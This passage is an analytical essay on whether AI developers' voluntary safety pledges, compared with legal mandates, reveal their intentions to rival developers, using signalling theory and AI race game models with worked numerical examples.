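# Voluntary and Mandatory Safety Commitments by AI Developers as Signals to Rivals

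## What a safety commitment can tell a rival

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make voluntary safety commitments, or pledges. These are public promises, not required by law, to test models before release, hold back a dangerous model, or let outsiders inspect their work. Governments have also begun to impose legal duties. Under a mandatory regime, every developer the law covers must test, audit, report or disclose, whether or not it would have chosen to.

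According to one argument, rivals can learn about a developer's intentions from a voluntary pledge but not from compliance with a law, because the developer chose to make the pledge, while a reckless company would have filed the same legally required report as a careful one. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of a line of game-theoretic research, comes close to stating the first half of this argument when it says that developers who voluntarily commit to safe procedures are "signaling to others their intentions". In that research, however, developers who sign a pledge accept punishment if they break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2021) likewise lets developers choose between going their own way and entering a binding agreement.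 Pledges in the AI industry seldom carry such penalties, so they usually lack a condition that the theoretical argument relies on. The second half of the argument, that compliance reveals nothing, is a deduction, and it holds only to the extent that the law leaves developers no choice.

### Why rivals want the information

Rivals are developers competing to build or release such models first. Their competition becomes a race when being first is so valuable that each has a reason to cut safety work. A developer in a race may be willing to slow down if the others do, but it must decide before knowing what they will do.

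*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader holds back. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist because each firm's best reply is to do what the other does. A believable promise is most useful at these intermediate levels, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

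Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), describes the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all companies would be better off if all were careful, yet each gains by cutting corners. In a strict, one-off prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so learning that its rival means well would not change its choice. Whether signals between developers matter therefore depends partly on whether the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, and on whether the companies expect to face each other again.

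A rival wants to know what a developer has already built and is now doing in secret, as well as what it intends. In a variant of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to abandon restraint. A promise may be good evidence of a developer's intentions but poor evidence of its hidden work.

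### Signals, types and cheap talk

The standard tool for such problems is the signalling game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the textbook form, in which a sender has a trait, called its type, that the receiver cannot see. In a used-car sale, for example, the type is the soundness of the car, which the seller knows and the buyer does not. For an AI developer, the type that matters here is how much speed it would give up for safety.

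A signal is an observable act or statement from which others can infer something they cannot see directly. For example, a thick folder of service records suggests that a car has been well maintained. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) treats anything an AI company visibly does or fails to do as a possible signal, whether or not anyone there meant to communicate.

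Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. A car seller's claim that "it runs beautifully" is cheap talk, since the owner of a wreck can say the same. A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile only, or mainly, for a sender who has the claimed trait. For example, offering a one-year repair warranty costs a seller little if the car is sound but a great deal if it is bad.

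If only the owners of sound cars offer the warranty, the two types separate, and buyers can tell them apart. The types pool if all sellers offer it, because buyers then learn nothing about a car from its warranty. A law that required every seller to give the same warranty would still give buyers free repairs, but it would force the types to pool, which is the reasoning behind the claim that compliance is uninformative.

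Partial pooling lies between full separation and complete pooling. Some owners of bad cars risk offering a warranty and others do not. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyzes this case with senders of high and low ability. High-ability senders always send the signal and low-ability senders sometimes do, so an observer who sees the signal becomes more confident, but not certain, that the sender has high ability. An observer who sees no signal can be sure the sender has low ability. In that model, ending complete pooling does not necessarily restore full information. Real safety pledges may well work this way, with the absence of a pledge revealing more than a pledge does.

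CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "costly signal" in a somewhat different sense in its brief *Decoding Intentions*: a statement or action whose sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. It distinguishes four mechanisms by when the price falls due:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for example to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
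- Sunk costs fall at the outset, as with money spent on test facilities.
- Installment costs fall later, as with continuing verification.
- Reducible costs fall at the outset too, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

One definition concerns a developer's conduct, and the other concerns its type, careful or careless. A penalty for backing down can hold a careless developer to its word as firmly as a careful one, so it gives some assurance about conduct. It reveals the developer's type only if a careless developer would not have risked the penalty in the first place. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements under sunk costs. Those are mandates, so if they signal anyone's intentions, they signal those of the government that imposes them.

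Rosenstock argues that if two companies publish the same ethical commitments, one sincerely and one to please customers and regulators, outsiders cannot tell them apart from their words alone, because nobody can observe an intention. Outsiders can instead look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator demonstrates its agility by leaping, whereas harmless frogs can and do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. The worth of a signal also depends on how others have used it. One trader who sells a 2 kg bag of rice as 5 kg damages only his own reputation, but if enough traders did the same, shoppers would stop relying on labels. On this view, a broken pledge damages its author's reputation and also lowers the value of the next company's pledge.

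### The commitments in use

Companies make some safety pledges jointly and to a government. The White House obtained a set of pledges in 2023, and six technology companies signed another, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. A joint pledge is hard for a rival to interpret because a company that might never have volunteered alone may sign to avoid being conspicuously absent. Social pressure can therefore produce pooling even without a legal requirement.

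Other pledges are made by a single company. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which protections must be in place once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such promises if-then commitments, and its main example is a model that could give expert-level advice on producing weapons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. According to Wildeford, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all had their own frameworks by February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment invented its example to keep it free of the commercial and legal aims that can shape a corporate policy. A rival reading a real framework must guess how much of it reflects those aims rather than concern for safety.

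A pause is a halt or delay in training or release. Rivals can sometimes observe one, and the developer loses time, which is scarce in a race. Calling for the ability to pause requires less sacrifice. The "Pacing the Frontier" open letter of July 2026 asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a later slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time, according to Fortune (2026). Many statements about slowing down are conditional pledges, which apply only if some condition is met, usually that rivals do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies and governments.

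This unconditional part took the form of voluntary outside testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic explains the arrangement as a substitute for full publication, since some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or has commercial value. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators have received everything "employee-like access" promised, because developers also have intellectual property to protect.

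The remaining kind of commitment is a legal duty to test, audit or disclose, and voluntary pledges can turn into such duties. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators required them, and to negligence law, where courts judge a company partly by what others in its industry normally do. A pledge that enough companies copy can therefore gain legal force without a new statute. Amodei asked governments to require other developers to match his own pledge on evaluators. If they had done so at once, the pledge would no longer have set Anthropic apart, because every developer would have had to do the same.

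### One act, several audiences

A public promise reaches everyone at once: rivals, regulators, staff, customers and investors. Anthropic's pledge on evaluators shows how differently they can take it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Governments interpreted the proposal differently. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The timing mattered to investors because Anthropic had confidentially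 submitted a draft filing for a possible public share sale. Romero mentions that the essay had been read as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take Amodei at his word.

Security professionals disagreed about the METR arrangement that followed. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it as exactly the oversight people had asked for, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied, in effect, that six people cannot audit a company of that size.

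Recruits can tell rivals that a company's safety commitments helped attract them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, leading the other company to overrate the practice's importance to recruiting.

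### Three questions to keep apart

In Amodei's story about recruits, the other companies changed their behaviour because they were losing candidates. They did not need to form any view of Anthropic's sincerity, which is awkward for the claim under test. Three questions therefore need separate answers: what a commitment reveals about intentions, what it assures about conduct, and whether it leads rivals to change course.

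Wildeford recounts that Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The promise may have reflected the company's intentions when it was made, but it gave no lasting assurance about conduct. Outside evaluators can provide evidence about conduct, though little about intentions. They can check whether a company follows the practices it claims "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in a quotation from The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Their findings would be useful to a rival even if the company had let them in purely to please investors. A mandate, like the compulsory car warranty, can assure conduct and change what rivals do without revealing anyone's intentions.

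Signalling theory can establish when an inference about intentions is sound, but not how large the costs are for real developers. Models of races show what rivals would do under stated assumptions, and their conclusions tend to be conditional. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. Laboratory experiments replace the assumed players with people, but they use a much simpler race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) acknowledges that its race was short, that the risk fell on the individual player rather than on everyone, and that its main findings, including the effect of an opponent's behaviour, came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered.

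Compliance records show what a developer did but reveal little about why. The only direct evidence on whether actual rivals respond to commitments is developers' public behaviour since 2022, but one developer acting after another does not prove that the first caused the second to act. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge soon after Amodei published it, which looks like a response. However, The Indian Express reported Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the company may already have been moving in that direction.

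How much a rival might still learn under a mandate depends on how much choice the law leaves developers. Mowshowitz alleges that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the document it meant "for real". If he is right, a rival would learn more about Anthropic's intentions from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law did not require.

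## When a pledge reveals intentions and what a mandate removes

A pledge reveals a developer's intentions to rivals only if developers with different intentions would make different choices about signing it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this happens among job applicants. An employer cannot see in advance how productive applicants will be, but it can see how much education they chose to get. Education distinguishes them only if the more productive applicants can get it with less money, time or effort. If it required the same from everyone, applicants facing the same wage offers would all get the same amount, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

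Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so workers have no reason to get any amount other than zero or y*. The less productive workers get no education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, which means y* is above 1. The more productive workers get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* is below 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people it hires will confirm whichever of these standards it started with.

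Education in this example makes nobody more productive, and it can leave both groups worse off. If a quarter of the workers are less productive and no one can signal, everyone earns the average, 1.75. When y* is 1.5, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them 1.25.

### The condition for AI developers

Call a developer careful if it would give up a good deal of speed for safety, and hasty if it would give up little. Let G be what a developer gains when rivals take it for careful rather than hasty, for instance because they stop rushing and so put less pressure on it to rush. Let c be the cost of the pledge to a careful developer and h the cost to a hasty one. The careful developer signs if G is greater than c, and the hasty one declines if G is less than h. The pledge separates them when both hold:

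c < G < h

A hasty developer that signs a pledge can either keep it and lose time or break it and face the consequences. Its loss from signing, h, is the smaller of the two, so it can lose little by signing even a demanding pledge if the consequences of breaking it are minor.

Suppose rivals think a developer is 40% likely to be careful, and the developer would gain 10 from their trust. A careful developer loses 4 by pledging, since it would have done most of the promised testing anyway. A hasty developer loses 14, whether it keeps the pledge or breaks it. The careful developer therefore signs, for a net gain of 6, while the hasty one declines because signing would leave it 4 worse off. Rivals who see a signature can raise their estimate that the developer is careful from 40% to 100%, and those who see a refusal can conclude that it is hasty.

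Suppose a hasty developer can sign, ignore the pledge and lose only 3 from bad publicity. As long as rivals trust signatures, it gains 7 by signing. Every hasty developer therefore signs, and rivals who understand this return to their original 40% confidence that a developer is careful. If the value of trust falls in proportion to that confidence, a signature is then worth only 4 to a careful developer, which is as much as it loses by signing. If confidence fell any further, careful developers would have no reason to sign.

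Hasty developers may also differ in how much they would lose by breaking the pledge. If half of them would lose 3 and the rest 14, only the first half signs. Among 100 developers, the signatories are then 40 careful ones and 30 hasty ones, so a signatory has a 57% chance (40 in 70) of being careful. A signature is now worth 5.7, which is enough to keep the careful developers signing.

Spence's warning about waste applies here too. If the pledge cost careful developers 7, they would still sign it and distinguish themselves from the others, but they would gain only 3. If nobody could pledge, every developer would get the 4 that comes with a belief of 40%.

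Job applicants in Spence's model enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he remarks that signalling costs do for them what reputation does for more prominent players. AI developers are few and prominent, so a rival can also judge their pledges by their records. But rivals have fewer chances to correct their beliefs than Spence's employers, who learn from each group of workers they hire. A rival sees only a handful of pledges, few of which are ever tested, and may misjudge them for years.

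### The same developers under a mandate

Suppose a law requires every developer to take a safety test. Careful and hasty developers both take it, so a rival that sees a developer take the test still puts the chance that the developer is careful at 40%. If only careful developers used to promise this testing, rivals lose information under the law, because they can no longer tell the two types apart. If every developer was already promising it, rivals lose no information.

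The result of a compulsory test can still help distinguish careful developers from hasty ones. Suppose 40 of 100 developers are careful, and that careful developers pass 90% of the time and hasty ones 50%. Then 36 careful and 30 hasty developers pass, so a developer that passes has a 55% chance of being careful (36 in 66). For a developer that fails, the chance is 12% (4 in 34). A pass is almost as informative as a signature on the voluntary pledge that half the hasty developers signed.

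Spence's terms help to explain why. He uses "signal" for things an applicant can choose to alter, such as education, and "index" for fixed attributes, such as age. Employers draw conclusions from both. A test result resembles an index because the developer cannot simply decide what it will be, so it can inform rivals even when nobody chose to comply. The strength of this evidence depends on the gap between the two pass rates. A test examines the model, and even a careful developer may have built a dangerous one. If both types of developer passed 90% of the time, a pass would leave rivals' estimate at 40%.

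A mandate may also change what developers do. Suppose 40% of developers are careful and always behave safely, while the other 60% are hasty and never do so voluntarily. If enforcement makes 90% of the hasty developers behave safely, a rival can expect safe conduct with a probability of 94% (40% from careful developers and 54% from hasty ones who comply), although its belief about any developer's intentions has not changed.

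| What the rival sees | Chance the developer is careful | Chance it behaves safely |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge available and no law | 40% | 40% |
| Signature that only careful developers give | 100% | 100% |
| Signature that every developer gives | 40% | 40% |
| Signature that half the hasty developers also give | 57% | 57% |
| Compulsory test taken, result unknown | 40% | 40% |
| Compulsory test passed | 55% | 55% |
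| Safe conduct required and enforced | 40% | 94% |

Pledges therefore reveal intentions that compliance does not only when the pledge is too demanding for hasty developers and nobody sees the results of the legal duty. Even then, the law may serve the rival better, because a perfectly separating pledge shows the rival which developers are careful but leaves the hasty 60% as dangerous as before. Knowing a developer's intentions remains valuable mainly for conduct that the law does not cover, such as work on a model the developer has not yet disclosed.

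### Four ways to make a pledge costly

In the example, the outcome depended on whether signing cost a hasty developer 14 or 3. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies the possible costs by whether the sender incurs them at the time of the signal or later, and by whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterward. These two distinctions produce the four mechanisms in CSET's brief.

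| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to release no model before outside testers report |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building a laboratory for safety tests |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
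| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that a trustee returns if the developer honours its pledge |

A promise binds a developer more firmly when the penalty for breaking it is larger. A developer that breaks a promise made in a press release may face a week of criticism, while one that breaks a contract with a heavy penalty would also lose money. The two promises could be worded identically, but perhaps only the contract would deter a hasty developer from making the promise.

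A sunk cost doesn't change the developer's later incentives. A company that has built a test laboratory can still skip the tests. Rivals can learn about the company's intentions from the expense only if a hasty company would have considered it a poor investment, and a hasty company with plenty of capital may decide the goodwill is worth the money.

Installment costs pose a particular problem because a developer may be able to stop incurring them. Quek observes that such a sender needs a further penalty for stopping, so installment costs must be backed by tying hands. CSET counts Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost.

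Most real signals combine several mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Anthropic's decision to admit METR staff also combines several mechanisms. Preparing the access was a sunk cost, supporting the evaluators is an installment cost, and backing out by expelling them would be embarrassing. That potential embarrassment probably matters most to a rival, since a large company can easily afford office space for six people.

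Quek tested how onlookers react to each mechanism in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely the first country was to carry it out. With sunk costs, average credibility was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost. Tied hands produced the same pattern, with no significant gain from a low cost and a clear gain from a high one. With installment costs, the difference between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

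These figures concern what members of the public believed about a fictional threat, whereas AI developers are trying to reassure their rivals. Still, they suggest that a half-hearted gesture may be no better than words alone, and that words alone can persuade some people. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a threat with no sunk cost found it credible. Quek also describes an earlier experiment in which participants played a signalling game for real stakes. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so their choices contained information about their resolve, but receivers gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

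### When the prize grows or the leadership changes

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, test the four mechanisms in a harder case, one involving states rather than companies. They ask how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, since adversaries who feared this might attack first.

In their model, one state is either restrained or aggressive, and a second state cannot tell which. The first state sends a signal, and the second then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the first state obtains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Sunk and installment costs never help the second state tell the two types apart. An aggressive state gains more from being left in peace than a restrained one does, because peace gives it time to become dominant. It will therefore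 accept any signaling cost that a restrained state would accept.

Spence's workers all valued a higher wage equally and differed only in their costs. The developers in the worked example likewise all valued trust at 10. But a hasty developer might use its rivals' restraint to pull ahead, and so value their trust at 16. It would sign even if breaking the pledge cost it 14. The separating condition must therefore compare each type's cost with that type's own gain, and in a race the least trustworthy developer may have the most to gain from trust. This seriously weakens the argument that voluntary pledges reveal intentions, because the usual remedy, making pledges costlier to break, becomes unreliable.

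Tying hands and reducible costs do better in the model. If the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least as large as the gain, both types of state send the signal and neither exploits its lead. The second state is then safe, even though it has learned nothing about the first state's intentions. A voluntary commitment can therefore have the property that the claim under test attributes to mandates. The two types separate only in the special case where an aggressive state would rather fight early than hold a decisive advantage and leave it unused, perhaps because it fears that others will catch up.

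Patell and Guest identify two problems that make such commitments harder to sustain. The first, the power-shift problem, is that the penalty has to match the temptation to break the promise when it falls due, and that temptation may be much greater than when the promise was made. A developer that would lose 14 by breaking its pledge has good reason to keep it if breaking it would gain only 10. If a far more capable model later raises the gain to 100, the same penalty will not deter the developer. The second problem is that concern for reputation may weaken when it is most needed. Voters might forgive a leader who made the country stronger by breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, and a dominant state has less need of other states' goodwill. Investors and customers could be just as forgiving towards a developer that won by breaking its pledge.

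The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. In the model, a restrained state may turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. The second state stays at peace only if the probability of this is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss if the first state exploited its lead. If it would lose 1 from war and 10 from exploitation, it can tolerate a risk of at most 10%, however sincere the original signal was.

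Companies also change their leaders and investors, which can change their intentions. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of becoming hasty before its pledge matters. Even if signing proves that it is careful today, the chance that it will behave safely later is only 80%. The enforced mandate depends less on developers' intentions, so the chance of safe conduct falls only from 94% to about 93%. The share of careful developers drops from 40% to 32%, but the law still restrains 90% of the others.

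Mandates have no such protection against a power shift. A fixed fine deters less as the prize grows, and a legislature can repeal a law. Even so, developers are in a better position than the states in the model, because a government can punish a company that breaks its commitments, while no comparable authority can punish a powerful state. Patell and Guest's doubts about whether penalties can ever be large enough therefore apply less strongly to companies than their doubts about changing intentions do.

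They also suggest a partial remedy for type shift. Diplomats who keep meeting their counterparts get new evidence about intentions, even though each statement they hear is cheap talk. Similarly, evaluators who work inside a developer for years could notice a change of priorities that a pledge signed at the start would not show. The standard of proof may also be lower than the model implies, because adversaries who are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only some additional confidence to refrain from attacking.

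### How a signal loses its meaning

Rosenstock asks what keeps a signal informative as more companies use it. One condition is that the signal should be hard to fake, like the gazelle's leap. Rosenstock treats being hard to fake as nearly interchangeable with being costly. In a model Rosenstock built with Cailin O'Connor, players who had betrayed a partner could apologize. Cooperation could evolve if the apology was either costly or hard to fake, provided the same players met often enough.

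A signal also needs uptake, meaning that enough companies send it and enough observers read it the same way. This limits how expensive the signal can be, since a very expensive one may ruin the company that sends it. In the worked example, a pledge that cost careful developers more than 10 would deter them as well as the hasty ones. Simplicity also helps uptake, but the safety of an AI system is complicated, and a signal that everyone can understand may leave out most of it.

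The remaining danger is gaming. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and the story of a colonial government whose bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. If hasty developers learned to train their models for the compulsory test and raised their pass rate from 50% to 80%, a pass would raise a rival's belief only from 40% to 43%. Voluntary pledges are open to a quieter form of gaming because their terms are often vague. A developer can gradually lower what it means by "adequate safeguards" without openly breaking its promise.

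Rosenstock compares the problem to the one university teachers have faced since ChatGPT arrived. An essay used to show that a student had learned something, and now it may show only that the student can use a chatbot. Teachers can police their students, set work that students cannot do well without learning, or try to make them want to learn. Rosenstock thinks that policing alone leads to an endless search for loopholes and that companies are unlikely to adopt the right values just because they are asked to, so careful design is the best hope. For a safety test, whether voluntary or compulsory, this could mean using problems that developers have not seen, so that the easiest way to pass is to build a safer model.

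### Silence about test results

A developer that declines to pledge may simply keep quiet, but silence can sometimes be as revealing as a statement. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. It applies when sellers can prove what they say, so that they can withhold information but cannot lie.

In a simple example, five developers have models that resist 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attempts to misuse them. Each knows its own score and can prove it. If all five stay silent, a rival will assume that each scores the average, 50%. The developers with 90% and 70% therefore do better by publishing. The average among the silent ones then drops to 30%, so the developer with 50% publishes too. The remaining two average 20%, so the developer with 30% also publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but everyone can infer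 its score. Economists call this unravelling.

Where unravelling works, a law that compels publication doesn't change what rivals know. Publication also reveals little about a developer's good intentions, because even a hasty developer with a decent score will publish to avoid the suspicion that silence would raise. Both results conflict with the claim that only voluntary acts are informative, since what rivals learn depends on whether the facts are disclosed.

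The process stops early if publishing harms developers enough. Suppose that publishing hurts each developer as much as losing 25 points from its apparent score, because the details would help competitors or criminals. The developers with 90% and 70% still publish. The other three then have an average of 30%, so the one with 50% would gain only 20 points by publishing, and all three stay silent. A rival can no longer tell a middling model from a very bad one. Anthropic gives reasons of this kind for showing evaluators material that it does not publish. The reasons are plausible enough that its silence on a given point does not necessarily mean it is hiding a bad result.

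Silence is also ambiguous when a rival does not know whether a developer has run the test. A developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has not tested, and a developer that fears a bad result can avoid testing. A law requiring every developer to take the test could make voluntary disclosure more informative, because rivals would know that a silent developer was withholding a result.

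Unravelling also depends on an agreed measure. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, can cover dozens of tests. Rosenstock points out that a company can mislead without saying anything false by stressing a good result and omitting poor ones on related measures. Readers tend to assume that the selection is fair. If each developer reports a different set of tests, rivals cannot easily see what is missing, let alone infer the worst from it. A developer may also be unsure which results count as good news, because proof that a model can find serious flaws in software may alarm a regulator but attract an investor.

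Finally, people have to draw the inference from a missing result, and field tests of disclosure in other industries show how far they do. A rival developer has expert staff and a strong interest in what the result would show, so it should be harder to fool than an ordinary customer. But it may not know whether the result exists, and it needs to know that to draw the inference.

### Doing more than the law requires

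Defenders of signalling argue that it can survive a mandate, because a careful developer can still distinguish itself by exceeding the legal minimum. If the extra step wins trust worth 10 but costs a careful developer 4 and a hasty one 14, only the careful developer gains by taking it, so the original condition holds again.

A successful law makes rivals' trust less valuable to a careful developer. Without the law, rivals could expect safe conduct from a careful developer and none from a hasty one. If enforcement makes 90% of hasty developers behave safely, the gap in expected safe conduct shrinks from 100 percentage points to 10. If the gain from trust shrinks in proportion, from 10 to 1, a step beyond the law that costs 4 is no longer worthwhile even for a careful developer. With these numbers, careful developers go beyond the law only while enforcement restrains fewer than 60% of hasty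 ones. A strong law therefore removes most of the reason to signal, so rivals learn less about developers' intentions, but they also have less need to know them.

This reasoning applies to extra effort on conduct the law already governs, but a pledge about other conduct keeps its full value as a signal. If a law covers only publicly released models, a promise to apply the same tests to models used inside the company could be as informative as any promise made before the law existed. The reply is therefore strongest where the law has gaps, and that is where rivals have most reason to look at developers' promises.

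A mandate can also lower the cost of the extra step. Once a law requires every developer to employ a testing team, running a few more tests costs little. If a hasty developer's cost falls from 14 to 8 while trust is still worth 10, it will take the extra step too, and that step will no longer distinguish it from a careful developer. Careful developers would then need to do something more demanding to stand out.

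A company may exceed the legal minimum for reasons other than concern for safety. It may be unsure how a regulator will interpret the rules, or be preparing for stricter ones. A large developer might adopt an expensive practice hoping the government will impose it on smaller competitors. To infer concern for safety, a rival would need to see the company keep exceeding the minimum after such motives had faded.

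Some careful developers may not make voluntary pledges. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, extend Spence's job-market signaling model to employers who have their own imperfect information about applicants, with some employers better informed than others. Some highly able workers then skip the signal, and the better-informed employers hire them at a profit. Published results from compulsory tests could give rival developers similar direct information. A careful developer with strong results might see no need for a further pledge, and a rival would be wrong to read its silence as a sign of haste. Kurlat and Scheuer also find that workers' decisions to signal and employers' use of their expertise reinforce each other, so the same market can settle into more than one pattern. Two industries under identical disclosure laws could likewise differ in how much their developers volunteer,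 even if those developers were equally careful.

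## Models that compare enforceable pledges with compulsory rules

The separating condition in the previous section concerns what a pledge reveals. The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors instead study how pledges change developers' conduct when someone punishes those who break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* compares such pledges with a rule that punishes all unsafe development. The pledges perform better in the model because the rule also suppresses risks that the model treats as worth taking.

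### The race without pledges

The underlying race model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race to complete W steps, and in each round each works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. Each round, the two also share an income, b, from products already on sale, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which is split if they tie. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

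The commitment paper sets W at 100, s at 1.5, c at 1, b at 4 and B at 10,000. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds, so each earns half the prize, or 50 a round, plus 2 in income and minus 1 for safety work, which makes 51. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, so half the prize is worth 75 a round to each. With income the total is 77, which they keep only if they avoid disaster. The same arithmetic gives the other average earnings per round:

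| Pairing | Disaster risk 20% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two safe developers | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Each of two unsafe developers | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Unsafe developer facing a safe one | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Safe developer facing an unsafe one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The prize dwarfs the other sums, so the pair does better working safely when the chance of avoiding disaster, multiplied by the extra speed, is less than 1:

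p > 1 − 1/s

At a speed of 1.5, this means a risk above 33%.

Developers change strategies by imitating one another. In a population of 100, a developer occasionally compares its earnings with another's and may copy that developer's strategy. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other developer earns and β is the strength of imitation. When β is 1, a developer copies one with equal earnings 50% of the time, one that earns 1 more 73% of the time, and one that earns 5 more 99% of the time. Developers also sometimes try a strategy at random, which can introduce strategies that no one was using.

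Safe work spreads more readily than unsafe work only if it earns more in total across the two kinds of opponent. An unsafe developer can win the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer can win only half, and only against another safe one. The condition is therefore stricter by a factor of three:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers choose to work safely without being prompted if the risk of disaster from unsafe work is above 78%. If the risk is below 33%, they work unsafely, and the pair is better off as a result. Han and his co-authors call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, where safe work would benefit both developers but unsafe work spreads.

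Up to a risk of about 67%, the race is a strict prisoner's dilemma, so a developer earns more by working unsafely whatever its rival intends to do. Between 67% and 78%, a developer that was sure its rival would work safely would earn more by working safely too. Reassurance alone could help in that range, but at lower risks the payoffs have to change.

Han and colleagues found that with more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where developers choose safety unprompted disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race. In a very long race, income from each round outweighs the distant prize, so safe work becomes the norm. The dilemma then reverses, and developers can be more cautious than is good for them as a group.

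### Where punishing every risk-taker does harm

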